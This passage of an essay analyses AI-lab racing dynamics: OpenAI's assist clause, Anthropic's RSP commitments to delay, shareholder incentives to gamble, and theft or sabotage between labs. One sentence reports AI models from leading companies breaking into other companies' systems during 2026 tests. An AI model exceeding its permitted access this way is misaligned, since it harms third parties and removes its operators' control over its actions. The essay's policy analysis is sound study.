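In its charter, OpenAI promises something much closer to accommodation. It commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

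The charter still contained this clause in 2026. Joining the leader would solve part of the declining company's problem, because the company would no longer have to rush to catch up. It would also give the leader more time for safety work, since the leader would have one fewer competitor.

But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for helping a rival hold. If it gives a rival a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 65, it could reasonably say that the rival will not get there "before we do" and continue competing. If the leaders of every company are slightly too confident in their own work, they may never think it is time to help a rival. OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival is careful enough, which is hard to admit about a company that has just overtaken it.

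OpenAI's more recent statements give the clause less weight. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as two ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The company's newer list of principles, which Altman published in April 2026 as *Our principles*, does not include the promise to assist. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before it goes further, but companies can do that while still competing.

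OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by Altman and others, says that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentrated power. On that view, joining the leader could be dangerous because it would leave fewer independent companies. An agreement between two leading companies to stop competing might also break antitrust law, a risk the charter clause does not mention. OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the clause's conditions.

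### Anthropic's promise to wait

Anthropic's commitment applies when the company is ahead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has an appendix on what the company will do in three situations.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
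| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor. In such a race, the appendix would not require Anthropic to delay, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. In an April clarification, Anthropic (2026) also stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

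The two commitments therefore have opposite effects on a company that falls behind. OpenAI should stop racing under its charter if a suitable rival is about to win, whereas Anthropic may stop waiting under its policy once a rival has caught up. The appendix does not specify how many months make a lead "significant", and Anthropic's commitment depends on what it believes about its competitors' unreleased models.

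Anthropic may have met the first half of the first condition by November 2026. It intends its threshold for automated research to reflect what it means by "highly capable". A company meets that threshold if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year, so models that usually improved ninefold in a year by some measure of effective scale would improve 81-fold.

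*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

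The second half of the condition is much harder to meet. The best model usually keeps its lead for seven weeks, so Anthropic can rarely have clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The commitment to delay is therefore least likely to apply in a close race, which is when companies have the most reason to neglect safety.

Anthropic defends this change by arguing that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another argument for it. Under the old policy, reaching a dangerous level of capability could force Anthropic to pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit that it had reached that level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the new version, adds that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, but accepts that the company let people believe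 it had committed to pausing even if others did not.

These arguments are reasonable if Anthropic would use its position to make the industry safer, but critics doubt that it needs to be first to do so. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which appears with commentary by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, is less absolute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that Anthropic's example influences other companies more when it leads, but still has some effect when it doesn't. He also admits that leading speeds up the whole field.

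In the same essay he announced that Anthropic would slow down voluntarily. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. The six-week delay is nearly as long as the median model stays on top of Epoch's index. The decision is good evidence that a leading company will risk some of its lead for safety, at least for a few weeks, but weak evidence of what it would do if it had fallen six months behind.

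### Owners who have little left to lose

Unlike a state, a company has owners who can lose only what they have invested, which gives them a reason to gamble. Suppose a trailing company owes its lenders 100. It can cut back and be worth 95, or spend everything on one more model that has a 20 per cent chance of success.

| Plan | Value of the company | Lenders receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
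| Cut back | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Gamble and succeed (20%) | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Gamble and fail (80%) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Average result of the gamble | 76 | 36 | 40 |

The gamble reduces the average value of the company from 95 to 76, but shareholders prefer it because the lenders bear most of the loss. Shareholders can also avoid bearing most of the harm to the public. If a badly tested model caused damage of 1,000, the shareholders of a company worth 95 would lose at most 95. A nearly worthless trailing company therefore has the least to lose by neglecting safety, unless its managers care about the harm for other reasons or could go to prison for it.

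State leaders can face similar incentives, as in Powell's model of a government that starts a war to stay in office. But they usually cannot escape the consequences of a defeat as easily as an investor can. An investor with shares in twenty start-ups may want each of them to take a large risk, since one success can pay for nineteen failures. The citizens of a declining power cannot spread their risk this way because they have only one country.

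A company has better ways to stop competing than a state does. Its owners can sell it to the rival that is beating them, and may prefer the rival's money to an uncertain recovery. After a sale, the buyer and seller no longer have conflicting interests, so neither has to trust the other's promises about how it will compete. A company can also go bankrupt. A court then divides what is left among its creditors, and its employees find other jobs. The equivalents for a state might be annexation or collapse, which its leaders and citizens have much more reason to fight.

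Courts also make bargains between companies easier to keep. Apple can sue Google if Google breaks their contract, but no court could have made Russia keep a promise to Germany in 1914. Enforceable contracts weaken the commitment problem without removing it, because they cover only what the parties wrote down and eventually expire. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its models amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. A company that stops building its own models has to accept some risk that its supplier will cut off access.

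### Theft and sabotage

Sabotage is the closest thing to a preventive attack that a company could carry out, since it would slow the leader down. Theft mainly helps the thief catch up, so it resembles espionage more than war. A hostile takeover could serve the same purpose as sabotage and still be legal. In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, whose board refused. Altman, who was not a neutral judge, said Musk was probably trying to slow down a competitor.

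There is some evidence of theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had been working secretly with two Chinese companies, one of which he had founded. He committed the crime to benefit a new competitor, but his start-up was far too small to count as a company that had fallen behind Google.

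In February 2026, Anthropic made a broader accusation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on the answers. If this is true, it is the best-documented case of trailing companies using forbidden methods as a strategy. However, the evidence comes from a competitor, and copying a model's answers does not stop its owner from making progress. Courts are also less useful in this case, because an American company would struggle to enforce its terms of service in China.

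No public evidence shows a trailing AI company sabotaging the leader's training runs or data centres. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its models, but he worked for ByteDance rather than a rival. According to Scripps News, AI models from leading companies also broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026, but there is no sign that their developers ordered the break-ins to hold back a competitor.

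Successful sabotage might stay secret, so a lack of public cases does not prove that it never happens. But a trailing company would usually gain little by sabotaging the leader. If five companies were equally close behind, the saboteur would have about a one-in-five chance of taking first place, and might keep it for only a few weeks. The other four would benefit just as much without risking prosecution.
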